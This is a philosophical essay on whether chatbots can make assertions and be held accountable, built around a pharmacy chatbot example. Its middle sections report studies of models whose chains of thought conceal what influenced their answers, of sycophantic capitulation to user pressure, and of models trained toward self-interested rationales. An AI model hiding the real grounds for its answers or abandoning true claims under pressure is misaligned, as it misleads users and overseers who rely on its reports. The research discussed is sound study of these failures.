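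Unlike the parrot, a chatbot does produce the sentences that follow from what it says. Asked whether a red thing is coloured, or whether it could also be green all over, it usually answers correctly. Sparrow and Flenady reply that this ability doesn't extend to action, since ChatGPT can't stop at a red light. That reply is weaker now that developers connect language models to software that acts. The pharmacy could let its chatbot block sales. If the chatbot then blocked the sale of the painkiller after writing that the combination was dangerous, its conduct would fit its words better than the two-year-old's did. Sparrow and Flenady could still say that nobody can hold the chatbot responsible if it fails to block the sale, but that repeats step 3, and the comparison with the parrot no longer adds anything to it.

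### Taking responsibility and acting for reasons

William Alston defined assertion without relying on Brandom's theory of content. On his definition, a speaker asserts a claim if she utters a sentence that explicitly presents it and thereby takes responsibility for its being true. To take responsibility, she must knowingly lay herself open to blame or reproach if the claim is false. The chatbot's "Yes, you can safely take these together" explicitly presents a claim. Whether the chatbot also takes responsibility for it depends on whether a system can lay itself open to blame, and the requirement to do so knowingly would exclude a system that knows nothing.

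Promises make it easier to see why an asserter might have to be a responsible agent. Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot tells a customer, "I promise to remind you to take your tablet tomorrow," and an automatic reminder arrives. The customer got what she wanted, but it doesn't follow that the chatbot made a promise, because a promise also puts somebody under an obligation to her. If the reminder hadn't come, she would have complained to the pharmacy. A reminder service can be reliable without having obligations of its own, and perhaps a source of information can too.

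Another requirement is that a speaker must act for reasons. On the standard philosophical account of agency, an agent has beliefs, desires and intentions that explain what it does. Computer scientists can explain a chatbot's output without mentioning any of these, but that doesn't settle whether the chatbot has them, just as describing a person's firing neurons doesn't settle whether the person has them. The answer depends on what beliefs, desires and intentions are, so this objection reopens the dispute over whether having beliefs is a matter of behaviour or of internal structure or consciousness.

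### Understanding that hearers have minds

Tiehen (2026), in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, avoids part of that dispute by leaving open whether language models have intentions. Tiehen argues that they can't have intentions about anyone's mental states, because they lack a theory of mind in the psychologists' sense, the ability to work out what others are thinking.

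Tiehen's argument begins with the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who holds that no system can learn what causes what from statistics alone. In church records from Murcia in Spain, covering 1600 to 1836, rain on a given day was 71% more likely if the local church had prayed for it in the previous month. The economists who studied the records don't think prayer caused the rain. Droughts led people to pray, and in that region droughts also tended to end in rain. In Pearl's notation, do(prayer) means that somebody steps in and makes the praying happen. If the economists are right, then

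P(rain | prayer) > P(rain), but P(rain | do(prayer)) = P(rain).

The records support the inequality but can't establish the equation, because they would look the same if prayer worked. A learner has to bring some causal assumptions of its own, and Pearl thinks ordinary language models start with none.

Tiehen then adds that a theory of mind is a theory about causes. It includes claims such as that bodily damage causes pain and that beliefs and desires together cause actions. A system that can't understand causes would therefore not understand what a belief is. On a Gricean account, asserting something requires intentions about the hearer's beliefs, and nothing could have such intentions without a concept of belief.

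Tiehen recognises that Pearl's view of language models is disputed. That view may not fit them well, because their training text records more than passive observation. It includes many reports of experiments, such as trials in which doctors gave a drug to half the patients, and many plain statements about what causes what. During fine-tuning, a model's outputs also affect the rewards it gets, so it learns partly from the results of what it does.

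Models also do well on psychologists' tests. Tiehen reports a 2024 study in which GPT-4 got 93% of the hardest questions right, compared with 82% for human adults. These questions involved six nested mental states, such as "I know that you believe that I want you to imagine..." Tiehen suggests that models pass by learning how words like "believe" and "want" occur together, without a causal theory of the states themselves. The study of Moore's paradox by Zheng and colleagues lends this some support, since most of the models recognised the absurd sentence but didn't reason consistently about what a speaker would say. But the study tested particular models on one kind of sentence, which falls well short of showing that no language model could have a concept of belief.

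Even if the argument succeeds, it depends on the Gricean account. Tiehen accepts that it might not apply to a model if, for example, asserting something only expresses a belief and doesn't require the speaker to think about beliefs. Small children are a good reason to look for such an account, because most three-year-olds tell their parents things but fail the best-known test of whether a child understands false beliefs. In that test, Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is out of the room, and the child has to say where Sally will look for it.

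### Respect between speakers

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, thinks the missing capacity is moral. Grice observed that speakers in a rational conversation cooperate, each trying to contribute what their shared purpose requires. Almotahari calls the attitude behind this cooperation "discursive respect". A speaker has it if she is disposed to give proper weight to what her partner wants from the conversation, and to act accordingly. For example, a pharmacist with discursive respect for a worried customer tries to give her the right answer.

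Almotahari infers that chatbots lack this attitude from what people owe them.

1. In a joint activity that depends on cooperation, anyone who receives respect owes it in return. Otherwise she is "mooching".
2. Nobody owes discursive respect to a chatbot. If a customer walks away while a pharmacist is in mid-sentence, she owes an explanation or an apology, but she owes nothing if she closes the chat window while the chatbot is still writing.
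3. So the chatbot has no discursive respect for her, and isn't a cooperative speaker.
4. Asserting, in the sense of passing on knowledge by giving one's word, requires the ability to be a cooperative speaker.
5. So chatbots can't assert.

The argument allows that chatbots may have beliefs and extensive knowledge of the world. It also applies to any substitute for respect that a chatbot might have. If such "quasi-respect" played the same role in conversation, it would create the same debt, and there is no such debt. Almotahari sets small children aside by reserving "assertion" for a special kind of cooperative exchange. Adults manage conversations with toddlers, and knowledge passes between them in a different way.

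The step from "we owe a chatbot nothing" to "it has no respect for us" is doubtful. A pharmacist on a telephone helpline might sincerely tell callers that they may hang up whenever they like. A caller who hangs up then owes her no apology, but she may still care a great deal about getting the answer right. Similarly, a chatbot could be disposed to serve its users' purposes without having purposes of its own that anyone could frustrate. Almotahari suggests that people owe chatbots no respect because disrespect can't harm them, for instance by making them "feel small". That is plausible, but it leaves open how a chatbot is disposed towards its users.

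### An output can be evidence without being testimony

The fifth step of the testimony-gap argument is that a machine's outputs alone give nobody a reason for belief. This is a stronger claim than Brandom makes about his parrot. According to Sparrow and Flenady, he allows in a footnote that a listener can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby, because squawks and red things reliably go together.

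The same reasoning works for the pharmacy. Suppose that 95% of the pairs of medicines customers ask about are safe together, and that the chatbot answers "yes" for 98% of the safe pairs and 10% of the dangerous ones. The probability that a pair is safe, given a "yes", is

(0.98 × 0.95) / (0.98 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05) ≈ 0.995.

The answer has raised the probability from 95% to about 99.5%. Roughly one "yes" in 190 would still concern a dangerous pair, which may be far too many for a blood thinner, but the output is evidence. The calculation works even if nobody has asserted anything. Almotahari makes a similar allowance, comparing what people learn from language models to what they learn from reliable clocks. A clock is an indicator because people can read the time from it, but it isn't an informant.

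Sparrow and Flenady accept that a person may form beliefs by watching a machine's outputs over time, but they place the responsibility for doing so on that person. So their fifth step holds only if "alone" excludes any knowledge of the machine's track record. The step is then less striking, because some philosophers, called reductionists, think human testimony needs similar support. They hold that a hearer's belief is justified only if she has ordinary evidence that she can trust what she is told. Their opponents think a hearer may presume a speaker is trustworthy until something suggests otherwise. If the reductionists are right, a pharmacist's word also gives little reason for belief to someone who knows nothing about pharmacists.

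The comparison with parrots and clocks is imperfect. The parrot's trainer could replace the squawk with a bell without changing what a listener learns, because the listener only has to match one signal with one state of affairs. The customer has probably never seen the chatbot's exact sentence before, so she can't have matched it with anything. She has to work out what it means and rely on the fact that sentences of this sort from this source are mostly true. The inference from reliability therefore needs the argument's first premise, that outputs have a public meaning. This dependence on meaning counts against Sparrow and Flenady's claim that outputs have no conceptual content, at least if content means what competent readers can correctly take from a sentence.

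If the output is only evidence, the customer loses someone to whom she can refer a challenge. When her daughter asks why she took both medicines, a customer who can answer "The pharmacist told me" can send her daughter to the pharmacist. If she can only say "The chatbot is usually right", she must defend her own judgement, as she would if she had relied on a barometer to predict the weather, unless the pharmacy accepts the claim as its own.

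### Whether a social status needs a psychological fact

Brandom's theory can also be used against the objection. If commitment is a status that people give one another, perhaps a speaker can have it whatever is going on inside her. A woman who signs a loan agreement while thinking about something else is still bound by it. People already hold chatbots to their statements in a somewhat similar way when they type "But you just told me it was safe."

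Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, accepts that the matter concerns status but denies that language models have it. Fenoglio argues that in a conversation between a person and a model, the person does all the scorekeeping. Only the person enforces standards of correctness, only people are accountable for acting on an output, and an output that nobody takes up has no standing. A more capable model would produce more persuasive sentences without changing any of this. The test for undertaking a commitment is "positional", meaning it concerns a speaker's place in a practice where others can challenge her and she bears the consequences. No benchmark could show that a system has passed this test, but Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could put an artificial system in that position.

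On Brandom's theory, recognition has to go both ways, so the chatbot and its users would have to keep score on each other. In one sense, a chatbot can do this. If a customer writes that she has stopped taking the blood thinner and later mentions this morning's dose, it can point out the conflict and ask which statement is right. Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on “LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons”*, would call this a simulation of scorekeeping. A child who copies "2, 4, 6, 8" from the wall conforms to the rule of adding two without following it. In Sambrotta's view, language models similarly only conform to patterns in text, so their outputs are "degenerate speech acts", which look like assertions but carry no commitment.

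The distinction is sound, but Sambrotta's evidence that models fall on the wrong side of it is mostly about how they work. Children learn to speak among people who correct them and treat them as answerable, whereas models acquire statistical associations, and Sambrotta thinks this remains true even when human raters mark their outputs as better or worse. This argument fits badly with the inferentialist theory behind it, which denies that any inner state or mechanism makes a speaker committed. If inferentialists are right, the mechanism inside a chatbot can't by itself show that the chatbot is uncommitted. That would depend on whether people treat it as answerable, and whether it does enough in return for that treatment to make sense.

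Inferentialists also disagree about which creatures their theory applies to. *Brandom and the brutes*, a paper in *Synthese*, argues that inferentialism gives no good grounds for limiting thoughts about the world to creatures that can offer and ask for reasons. On that view, having thoughts with content would depend less on being a full participant in conversation, although a dog that has thoughts about its dinner would still not be making assertions.

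People can't create a speaker just by treating something as one. If a village decided to treat Brandom's parrot as committed to its squawks, the decision would have no effect, because the parrot would do nothing differently when someone challenged it. So being a speaker seems to require responding suitably to challenges. It is much less clear that it also requires a particular mental state behind those responses.

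### Companies

Companies seem to show that a speaker can have the status even if people dispute whether it has mental states. Suppose the pharmacy is part of a chain whose website states, "We check every prescription twice." Customers can challenge that claim, journalists can ask for the chain's records, and the chain may have to withdraw it. Philosophers disagree about whether companies literally believe or intend anything, but people can complain about a company's claims without settling that question.

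A group's claim can differ from what most of its members believe, so "the chain states" is not just shorthand for what some employee states. Suppose three experts sit on the chain's medicines panel, which endorses a drug as "effective and safe" if a majority finds it effective and a majority finds it safe. The first expert thinks it is both. The second thinks it is effective but unsafe, and the third thinks it is safe but ineffective. Each question gets two votes out of three, so the panel endorses the drug and is committed to a claim that two of its three members think is false. Philosophers call this kind of result the discursive dilemma.

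The better reply is that companies contain people who can answer for what the company says. When a customer challenges the panel's statement, somebody reads the letter, understands what is at issue, looks up the votes and decides whether to defend the claim. That person can feel embarrassed about a mistake and press colleagues to correct it. The chatbot contains no such person. The company analogy therefore supports only the claim that a group can have commitments of its own before anyone settles whether the group has a mind of its own. It doesn't show that something could have commitments if no minds were involved anywhere.

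Someone could extend the analogy by imagining that the chain gradually replaces its staff with software until programs draft the statements, read the complaints and issue the corrections. If customers got equally good replies throughout, it would be hard to say when the chain stopped making claims. But they would probably look for the owners if something went seriously wrong, which suggests that they had been relying on people in the background all along. In the actual case, the pharmacy and the software firm employ many people who can reply, which more directly supports holding those companies accountable than holding the chatbot accountable.

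### Miller on error and responsibility

This dispute has also arisen in scientific publishing. In 2023 the Committee on Publication Ethics and the World Association of Medical Editors opposed naming AI systems as authors, on the grounds that such systems can't take responsibility for their work, and the journal *Nature* adopted the same policy. Miller (2023) argues in *Holding Large Language Models to Account* that this reason fails, because a language model that can make a real scientific contribution can also take responsibility in the only sense that journals can demand of everyone.

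Miller's argument is conditional, and leaves open whether language models really use language or contribute to science.

1. A language model's only outputs are words, so it can contribute to science only if it really uses language.
2. Following Wittgenstein, using language means following public rules.
3. Anything that follows a rule can also break it systematically, as language models do when they produce fluent falsehoods.
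4. Being responsible for errors means no more than being able, in principle, to learn from them.
5. Developers can always use a model's errors to train it further, so it can learn from them.

On this view, anything that uses language and can be systematically wrong can also be responsible, and the editors' second test adds nothing to the first.

Miller defends the fourth step by looking at what journals accept from people. Dead scientists remain authors although they can't answer letters or face punishment. Institutions seldom punish misconduct, and some authors repeat their offences. *Science* lists the Meta team that built CICERO, a Diplomacy-playing program, as a group author, although the team has no legal personality. Miller also argues that caring about the truth can't be the test for authorship, because journals don't exclude sociopaths.

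These cases show that journals don't hold every author to a demanding standard, but exceptions to a requirement don't show that the requirement is empty. A dead author could have answered for the paper while she was alive, and the Meta team is made up of people who can reply to critics. An editor might sensibly require that someone be able to answer for a paper when it appears, even though that person won't be able to do so forever.

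Another problem with the fifth step is that somebody else decides whether the model learns. A clock that runs ten minutes slow is systematically wrong and its owner can correct it, but the clock isn't responsible for the time it shows. Miller can reply that a clock follows no rules, whereas further training continues the process by which a model learned to follow them. That difference is real, but a pharmacist who discovers her mistake can decide to check the handbook next time, while the pharmacy's chatbot will write the same sentence tomorrow unless the software firm retrains it or changes its instructions. Miller has shown that such a system is correctable, which in Leighton's terms makes it norm-sensitive but is not enough to make it norm-responsible.

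### Denying a status without denying a mind

Several versions of the objection depend on disputed claims about mental states. Tiehen's version depends on whether language models have concepts of belief and intention. Almotahari's allows them beliefs but denies that disrespect can harm them. The requirement to act for reasons depends on what intentions are. Someone who wants to stay neutral about AI minds can neither use these versions to exclude chatbots nor assume that chatbots meet their requirements.

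Sparrow and Flenady's argument is different because its formal steps mention only responsibility. Those steps leave open why nobody can hold a machine responsible, and their own explanation is designed to avoid a claim about what machines feel. To hold someone responsible, they argue, we must be able to imagine her feeling remorse. People distinguish remorse from irritation at being caught partly by faces and tones of voice, and with something like a filing cabinet, nobody would know what to look for. Their point is that the words "remorse" and "punishment" have no clear use where nobody could tell the real thing from an imitation. They draw this idea from Wittgenstein and admit that tying moral agency to a certain kind of body is controversial.

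If this argument works, it rules out machines as responsible agents without first settling what mental states they have. But it is so sweeping that it also applies to companies. A pharmacy chain has no face to show whether it is sorry, so by this argument it could be responsible only through its members. The argument also concerns remorse and punishment, which matter to moral blame, but asking for the evidence behind a claim about two medicines seems to make sense without either. A six-year-old who has to explain why she thought the cat was in the garden needn't feel remorse.

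The objection could instead rest on current practice. When the chatbot's answer puts a customer in hospital, her family complains to the pharmacy, and no institution exists where they could hold the chatbot itself to account. We can observe this without a theory of mind. But it is a fact about how people treat chatbots now, so it doesn't show that machines could never assert. The claim that no change in practice could make a chatbot answerable needs a further reason, and most of the reasons people give concern what a chatbot can believe, intend or feel.

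## Giving reasons, keeping to a claim and taking it back

The argument's third premise is that challenge, defence and retraction are public performances. If so, people can judge how well a chatbot performs them without knowing what lies behind the performance. The customer's daughter can ask the pharmacy's chatbot how it knows that the two medicines are safe together, tell it that it is wrong, and come back next week to see whether it has changed its answer. Current models readily defend their answers, but the defence may leave out what led to the answer. They can also drop a true claim under pressure, and they can't make a retraction last without help.

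### Whether the stated reasons produced the answer

Many language models write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers call it faithful if it reports the factors that actually led to the answer. Nobody can tell this from the text alone, so researchers ask a multiple-choice question twice, adding a hint the second time, such as a note that a professor favours option C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions it. When Chen and colleagues ran this test in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

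Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 "open-weight" models, whose developers publish the numbers that training produced. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and with each of six kinds of misleading hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. When models switched answers, their chains of thought acknowledged the hint between 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) of the time. Across the models, the rate was lowest (35.5%) for hints about an answer the model had supposedly given before.

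The best of these models therefore usually write down what influenced them in their chain of thought, but a customer may see only the final answer. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) took 10,506 responses in which a model chose the wrong option that the hint favoured, and searched both the chain of thought and the answer for words connected with the hint. These words appeared only in the chain of thought in 55.4% of cases, in both texts in 32.4%, in neither in 11.8%, and only in the answer in 0.5%. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale had the most faithful chains of thought in the first study, yet in 92.5% of its cases here it mentioned the hint in its chain of thought but not in its answer.

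These figures are rough because Young searched for words such as "professor", "pattern" and "source", and a long chain of thought may well contain "source" for some other reason. The results also varied with the type of hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, models mentioned it in both texts 58.8% of the time. When it involved improperly obtained information, such as a leaked answer key, 62.7% of responses mentioned it only in the chain of thought. Young suspects that training causes the gap, because rewarding only correct answers gives a model no incentive to include everything that influenced it.

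Even a chain of thought that mentions the right factor may have played no part in producing the answer. Young reports that Lanham and colleagues (2023) tested for this by cutting chains of thought short or inserting mistakes into them, then checking whether the answers changed. How much the answers changed varied greatly between tasks.

If the daughter wants to know whether the medicines are safe together, she needs a justification, meaning grounds that support the claim, whether or not those grounds produced the answer. A pharmacist who answers from habit and then finds support in the handbook has still justified her claim. But if the daughter wants to know why the chatbot got it wrong, or whether it will do so again, she needs an explanation of what produced the answer. Suppose chatbot B, which favours overstocked painkillers, defends a false answer by citing a reassuring drug study. Someone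 who believed the study had led to the answer would try to fix the chatbot's medical data and leave its bias towards those painkillers in place.

Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Follow the Norm* that an unfaithful rationale can still serve accountability. They treat a model as a "proxy actor" and its rationale as the account that Bovens's definition requires an actor to give. They think auditors can learn from a rationale even if the model composed it after the fact, because it shows which priorities the model's training favours. They trained three small models on self-interested rules of conduct and gave them 100 dilemmas, such as whether to reveal a secret. The models' rationales shifted from safety towards self-interest, though instructions in the prompt could reverse this. A rationale can therefore be useful evidence about training, but a forum that treats it as a true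 account of how the model reached a particular answer may judge the wrong conduct.

### Keeping to a claim under pressure

A speaker who drops a well-supported claim as soon as somebody objects isn't defending it. Language models are known for sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user whether or not the user is right. Sharma and colleagues found it in five AI assistants in 2023, and suspected that human raters had rewarded agreeable answers during training. It can happen even when the user doesn't argue. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) points out that people can convey a belief by presupposing it, as a customer would by asking, "Since these are safe together, which should I take first?"

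Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026 on claims that hardly anybody doubts: 2 + 2 = 4, the Earth is round, evolution is true, the Moon landings happened, and Madrid is the capital of Spain. Each conversation began with a false statement, such as "The Earth is flat", which the model rejected. The researchers then applied pressure without offering any evidence about the claim. They appealed to friendship, argued that a model trained on text has no real knowledge, used its earlier concessions against it, and criticised its way of arguing. A model "capitulated" if it endorsed the falsehood or openly suspended judgement, but not if it only said that it wasn't certain.

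Every model gave way at some point. The October models typically did so within three to eight turns, and appeals to personal trust were enough to persuade all eight. Some agreed that Barcelona was the capital of Spain after accepting that friends must trust each other. Some of the February models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, resisted such appeals and gave way only after longer arguments, for example that a system that can't check its own reasoning has no right to reject any particular claim.

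The study shows that these failures can happen, but not how often. Sokol and colleagues ran each conversation five times and recorded a failure if it occurred even once. They refined their prompts until they worked, and some prompts demanded a plain statement with no caveats, so some answers may have been role-play, even though the researchers excluded openly hypothetical ones. The paper also gives conflicting accounts of whether conversations stopped at the first capitulation. The researchers didn't test people in the same conversations, so we can't say that people would have done better.

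Someone who can't answer a clever sceptic can still say, "I don't know what's wrong with your argument, but two and two make four." The most interesting finding is that none of the models did this when they gave in. They kept to a claim while they could answer the latest objection, and withdrew it when they couldn't. This is a serious weakness in a source of medical advice, because a worried customer may keep objecting until the chatbot runs out of replies.

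Refusing to withdraw claims wouldn't by itself make a chatbot answerable either. A chatbot that never withdrew anything would pass this test, but it would also keep a false claim after a pharmacist showed it the correct page of the handbook. Sokol and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wilie and colleagues in which even large models did little better than chance at revising conclusions when given new evidence. The models sometimes changed their answers too readily and sometimes didn't change them when they should have. A customer needs a chatbot that withdraws false claims much more often than true ones.

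Even if a chatbot withdraws false answers more often than true ones, most of its withdrawals may be mistakes. Suppose that 95% of its answers are true, and that when a customer types "Are you sure?", it withdraws 60% of its false answers and 10% of its true ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it withdraws 30 of the 50 false ones and 95 of the 950 true ones. About three quarters of the withdrawn answers are therefore true, and a customer who takes every withdrawal as an admission of error will usually be wrong. Asking is still useful, because only about 2.3% of the answers it keeps are false, down from 5%.

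Sokol and colleagues note that OpenAI reported training GPT-5 to be less sycophantic, and that Anthropic described training data for its later model Opus 4.7 that covered users pushing back. They would count a model's resistance to pushback as a sign of real steadiness only if it held up against kinds of pressure that the training hadn't covered.

### Corrections that last

A chatbot's corrections and apologies usually change nothing in the next conversation. Concessions didn't carry over either in the study by Sokol and colleagues, who started each run in a fresh chat. A model that had just agreed that the Earth was flat rejected the idea again at the start of the next run.

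This forgetting both protects and harms customers. A user who talks the chatbot into an error can't affect its answers to the next person, but the daughter's valid objection is lost too. A chatbot that learned directly from every user would keep both the error and the objection, so somebody has to decide which corrections to keep. The pharmacy could have a pharmacist check each reported error against the handbook and add confirmed corrections to the material the chatbot consults. Later customers would then benefit from the correction, although the chatbot would have done little to make it.

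It is also unclear who is still committed to a claim once the conversation is over. If Chalmers is right that the quasi-agent in a chat is tied to that conversation, it no longer exists when the daughter returns a month later. The software firm may also have replaced the model by then. The online essay *LLM-generated text is not testimony* argues that there is no thinker behind such text whom readers could question, hold to any norms, or hear from again as the thought develops.

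People handle this problem by attaching commitments to official roles. A new head pharmacist can withdraw her predecessor's advice, and customers can ask her to, because she speaks for the same pharmacy. A new model can write that the old model's answer was wrong, but this is a retraction only if both models speak for someone who was committed to the answer all along. According to *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026), a model trained on text inherits the traces of human testimony but not the standing of a witness. Review and correction can begin when a person or institution takes up the output.

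Jing (2026), in *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?*, sets out what a community needs in order to rely on a judgement, without settling whether models understand anything. Readers must be able to go back to the original materials and earlier versions, and to find out what would count as a reason for withdrawing the judgement. A person or an explicit structure must also give reasons and bear the consequences. The pharmacy could meet these conditions with an archive of conversations, a dated list of corrections and a named pharmacist in charge, even if the model that wrote the answer is no longer running.

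### Certificates of grounds

The pharmacy might therefore build the system around the model to report the real grounds for claims and keep to those claims, instead of expecting the model to do so. *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* (Jülich, 2026) proposes something like this for high-stakes matters such as health, liberty, legal status and public debate. On these matters, a system may assert or deny a claim only if it can present a certificate of its grounds that an auditor can check and the public can contest. Otherwise it must return "Undetermined".

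The idea comes from the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, who thought that mathematicians may assert only what they have constructed a proof of. For example, nobody has proved that the digit 7 appears infinitely often in the decimal expansion of pi, or that it doesn't. On Brouwer's view, nobody is yet entitled to assert even that it either does or doesn't, though most people would. Jülich borrows the demand for a proof but not Brouwer's view of truth. When a system returns "Undetermined", this means only that the system isn't entitled to assert or deny the claim, which may well be true.

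A certificate states the claim, the evidence that settles it, the assumptions, the date, and where the evidence came from. It must concern the case at hand, and its evidence must settle the question under rules declared in advance. Citing real sources isn't enough. Jing imagines a historical report whose citations are all genuine but whose main conclusion just repeats another scholar's view without examining the evidence against it.

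The pharmacy's chatbot could answer "No, these aren't safe together" on the basis of a handbook entry warning against the combination. But it couldn't answer "Yes" just because there was no entry, since the handbook's editors may never have considered the pair. The rules would have to specify what counts as evidence of safety, such as a statement that the editors had reviewed both medicines and found no interaction.

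Certificates would help a system give reasons, keep to a claim and take it back. If the system can't issue an answer until a certificate passes the check, the answer depends on the grounds in the certificate, whatever happened inside the model. Appeals to friendship wouldn't change the answer, because they add nothing to the record. A dated certificate also remains after the firm replaces the model. But the check mustn't depend on the model alone. When a certificate relies on a prose document, Jülich requires something other than the model that extracted the finding to confirm that the document supports the claim.

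### The secretary and the oil leases

Jülich's main example is fictional. A cabinet secretary has leased out government oil reserves on very favourable terms, and people say that the oil company's executives gave him loans and gifts. Citizens ask a chatbot whether he "engaged in serious corruption". Under the standard that the chatbot has to apply, the answer is yes only if the record establishes all of the following:

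- he held the office;
- he awarded the leases;
- their terms were better than the market would have given;
- he received a benefit;
- the benefit was worth at least $500,000;
- he received it in exchange for the leases.

At first, the record shows only that he held the office and awarded the leases. The transfer documents are incomplete, and the evidence puts the benefit between $300,000 and $800,000. The threshold lies inside that range, so the evidence doesn't show whether the benefit reached it. No official body has found that the payments bought the leases. The chatbot returns "Undetermined" and lists what is missing. Jülich wouldn't let it say that corruption is "likely", because readers would take that as a verdict.

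Then a congressional committee publishes a report based on subpoenaed documents and sworn testimony. The committee concludes that the secretary took substantial payments in exchange for favourable terms. The new records narrow the value to between $760,000 and $840,000, entirely above the threshold. Every condition is now met and there is no certificate for the other side, so the chatbot may assert that the secretary engaged in serious corruption, and it attaches the certificate.

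A citizen replies that she accepts the committee's finding but wants to know who set the threshold at $500,000, and on what grounds. Her question matters because the verdict depends on that number. Any threshold up to $760,000 would give the same result. At $800,000, the answer would go back to "Undetermined", since the benefit's value might be above or below it. At $900,000, this benefit would definitely be too small, but the chatbot still couldn't deny that the secretary was corrupt, because he might have received another benefit, and a system can't deny an open-ended accusation without ruling out every way it could be true.

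Evidence about the secretary cannot show that $500,000 is the right threshold. Jülich leaves that decision to legal, democratic or professional institutions, and holds that they, rather than the machine, must defend it. The certificate shows the citizen the number. A chatbot that combined everything into one corruption score would also have applied some threshold, but she wouldn't have seen it and so wouldn't have known what to ask about.

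### What it would take always to answer

Jülich also gives a short proof, which he calls a design lemma, about systems that never answer "Undetermined". Suppose a system answers yes or no to every question within its scope and backs every answer with a certificate that proves or refutes the claim. Running the system and reading its certificates would then be a method for deciding every such question, with proof. Where no such method exists within the system's rules and resources, the system cannot do both.

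The proof is almost immediate, and it shows what designers have to give up. The pharmacy could keep both promises for a fixed list of medicines if experts had classified every pair. Once it adds a medicine that nobody has tested alongside the others, it has four options. It can let the chatbot answer without a certificate, treat the lack of evidence for safety as proof of danger, remove the new medicine from the chatbot's scope, or allow "Undetermined". Jülich prefers the last because the other options either weaken the standard of proof or leave out the hard cases. The other options can also make a system look better than it is. Two chatbots may have identical figures even if one returns "Undetermined" less often because it has new evidence and the other because it no longer accepts difficult questions.

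The lemma doesn't apply to the corruption case, as Jülich points out. It assumes certificates that amount to proof, and a committee's finding can be wrong. So for claims about politics or medicine, the case for "Undetermined" rests on his argument about what systems owe the public, and the lemma supports it only by analogy.

### Reliable sources that show no grounds

Reliabilists would object that a source doesn't have to show its grounds. On their view, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. People reasonably trust a good thermometer without knowing how it works. If the pharmacy's chatbot answers 99% of questions correctly, customers seem justified in believing its answers too.

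Jülich replies that reliability belongs to a process or a class of cases, while a citizen is asked to accept one claim. He quotes Saxena's observation in *Assertion without a speaker* (2026) that nothing attaches "the address of a ground" to a language model's output. Someone who suspects that an output is among the 1% that are wrong has nothing definite to challenge. A certificate gives her the evidence, the way the claim was broken down and the standard applied, and she can dispute any of these.

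Jülich also thinks machines need a stricter rule than people do. A journalist who makes a false accusation can be named, corrected and sued, so it is acceptable for her to give her grounds afterwards. A machine's verdict may reach the public without anyone who can clearly be held responsible in this way, and many of the people it reaches will never contest it. This argument is weaker if, for example, the pharmacy has publicly accepted responsibility for its chatbot's answers, because customers can then demand the grounds from the pharmacy later. Jülich would say that accepting responsibility doesn't supply any grounds. That is true, but it is also true of the journalist, who is still allowed to give her grounds later.

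Showing readers the grounds for a claim may not change what they do, either. Jülich cites a 2026 experiment by Knor and colleagues on political searches, in which cues such as cited sources didn't make participants significantly more likely to choose to check an answer. He takes this as a reason to demand grounds before a system speaks. But the result also suggests that most people would ignore the certificates, so their value would depend mainly on auditors, journalists and the few readers who do check.

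Jülich's position and reliabilism are closer than they first appear. Jülich accepts that reliability can affect whether grounds are adequate, and he allows a certificate to include statistical guarantees if the declared rules state how to get from the guarantee to the claim. A reliabilist could therefore propose a rule that a chatbot may call two medicines safe if it has been right in 99.9% of similar cases. Jülich could reasonably ask which cases count as similar and who checked them, and anyone could debate those questions about the rule. But he can't accept a good track record that the developer keeps private.

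### The costs of "Undetermined" and who sets the standard

A strict rule will leave some people without an answer. Suppose a reliable chatbot answers 1,000 questions about medicines and gets 10 wrong. A chatbot with certificates answers 700 of them, gets one wrong, and returns "Undetermined" for the other 300. Whether this is an improvement depends on what the people who asked those 300 questions do next. If a pharmacist answers them, it almost certainly is. If they guess or ask a friend, and more than 3% of them end up with a wrong answer, the certificates have led to more mistakes than they prevented.

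Jülich recognises that returning "Undetermined" has consequences. A benefits office may have to decide a claim by a legal deadline whether or not the system can certify an answer, so it needs a separate rule for what to do in the meantime. People with few or poor-quality records will probably get "Undetermined" more often and suffer more of the delays. For a politician, months of "Undetermined" can sound like an accusation. Jülich suggests that systems also assess specific allegations, such as a particular payment for a particular lease, because evidence can refute these even when it can't clear someone of corruption in general.

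Other proposals would withhold less. As Jülich describes it, Wu's *From Capability to Assertability* (2026) asks whether a claim is presented in a way that suits the evidence, and accepts a qualified claim when the evidence is limited. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) would have a system reduce a scientific claim to the strongest version the evidence supports. A chatbot following this approach might tell a customer, "The handbook lists no interaction between these medicines, but I found no study of the two together." Jülich's rule permits the same sentence if each part has its own certificate. The approaches differ over "These are probably safe together", which Jülich would forbid if customers would act as though it meant yes.

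A system also has to work out which claim a sentence makes before it can look for a certificate, and Jülich doesn't claim to have solved this for free-flowing conversation. A misleading truth such as "Many people take these two medicines" might therefore pass as a harmless statistic. For now, he proposes fixed templates, which would suit a drug-interaction checker better than a chatbot.

The dispute over who sets the standard is harder to resolve, because certificates depend on institutions that may be at fault. If the secretary's allies controlled the congressional committee, its report could clear him and still satisfy every formal requirement. The certificate would show that the chatbot had relied on the committee, and citizens could challenge the committee's finding, but somebody else would have to discover that the committee was corrupt.

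## Whether a system with nothing to lose can be sanctioned

The argument's fourth premise is that people can impose consequences without knowing anything about an AI system's inner life. A court can certainly impose them on the pharmacy. The chatbot is a harder case, because a consequence may count as a sanction only if it is bad for its target. If so, and if nothing is bad for a chatbot, correcting it, restricting it or switching it off would not hold it to account.

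### Two requirements and a thermometer

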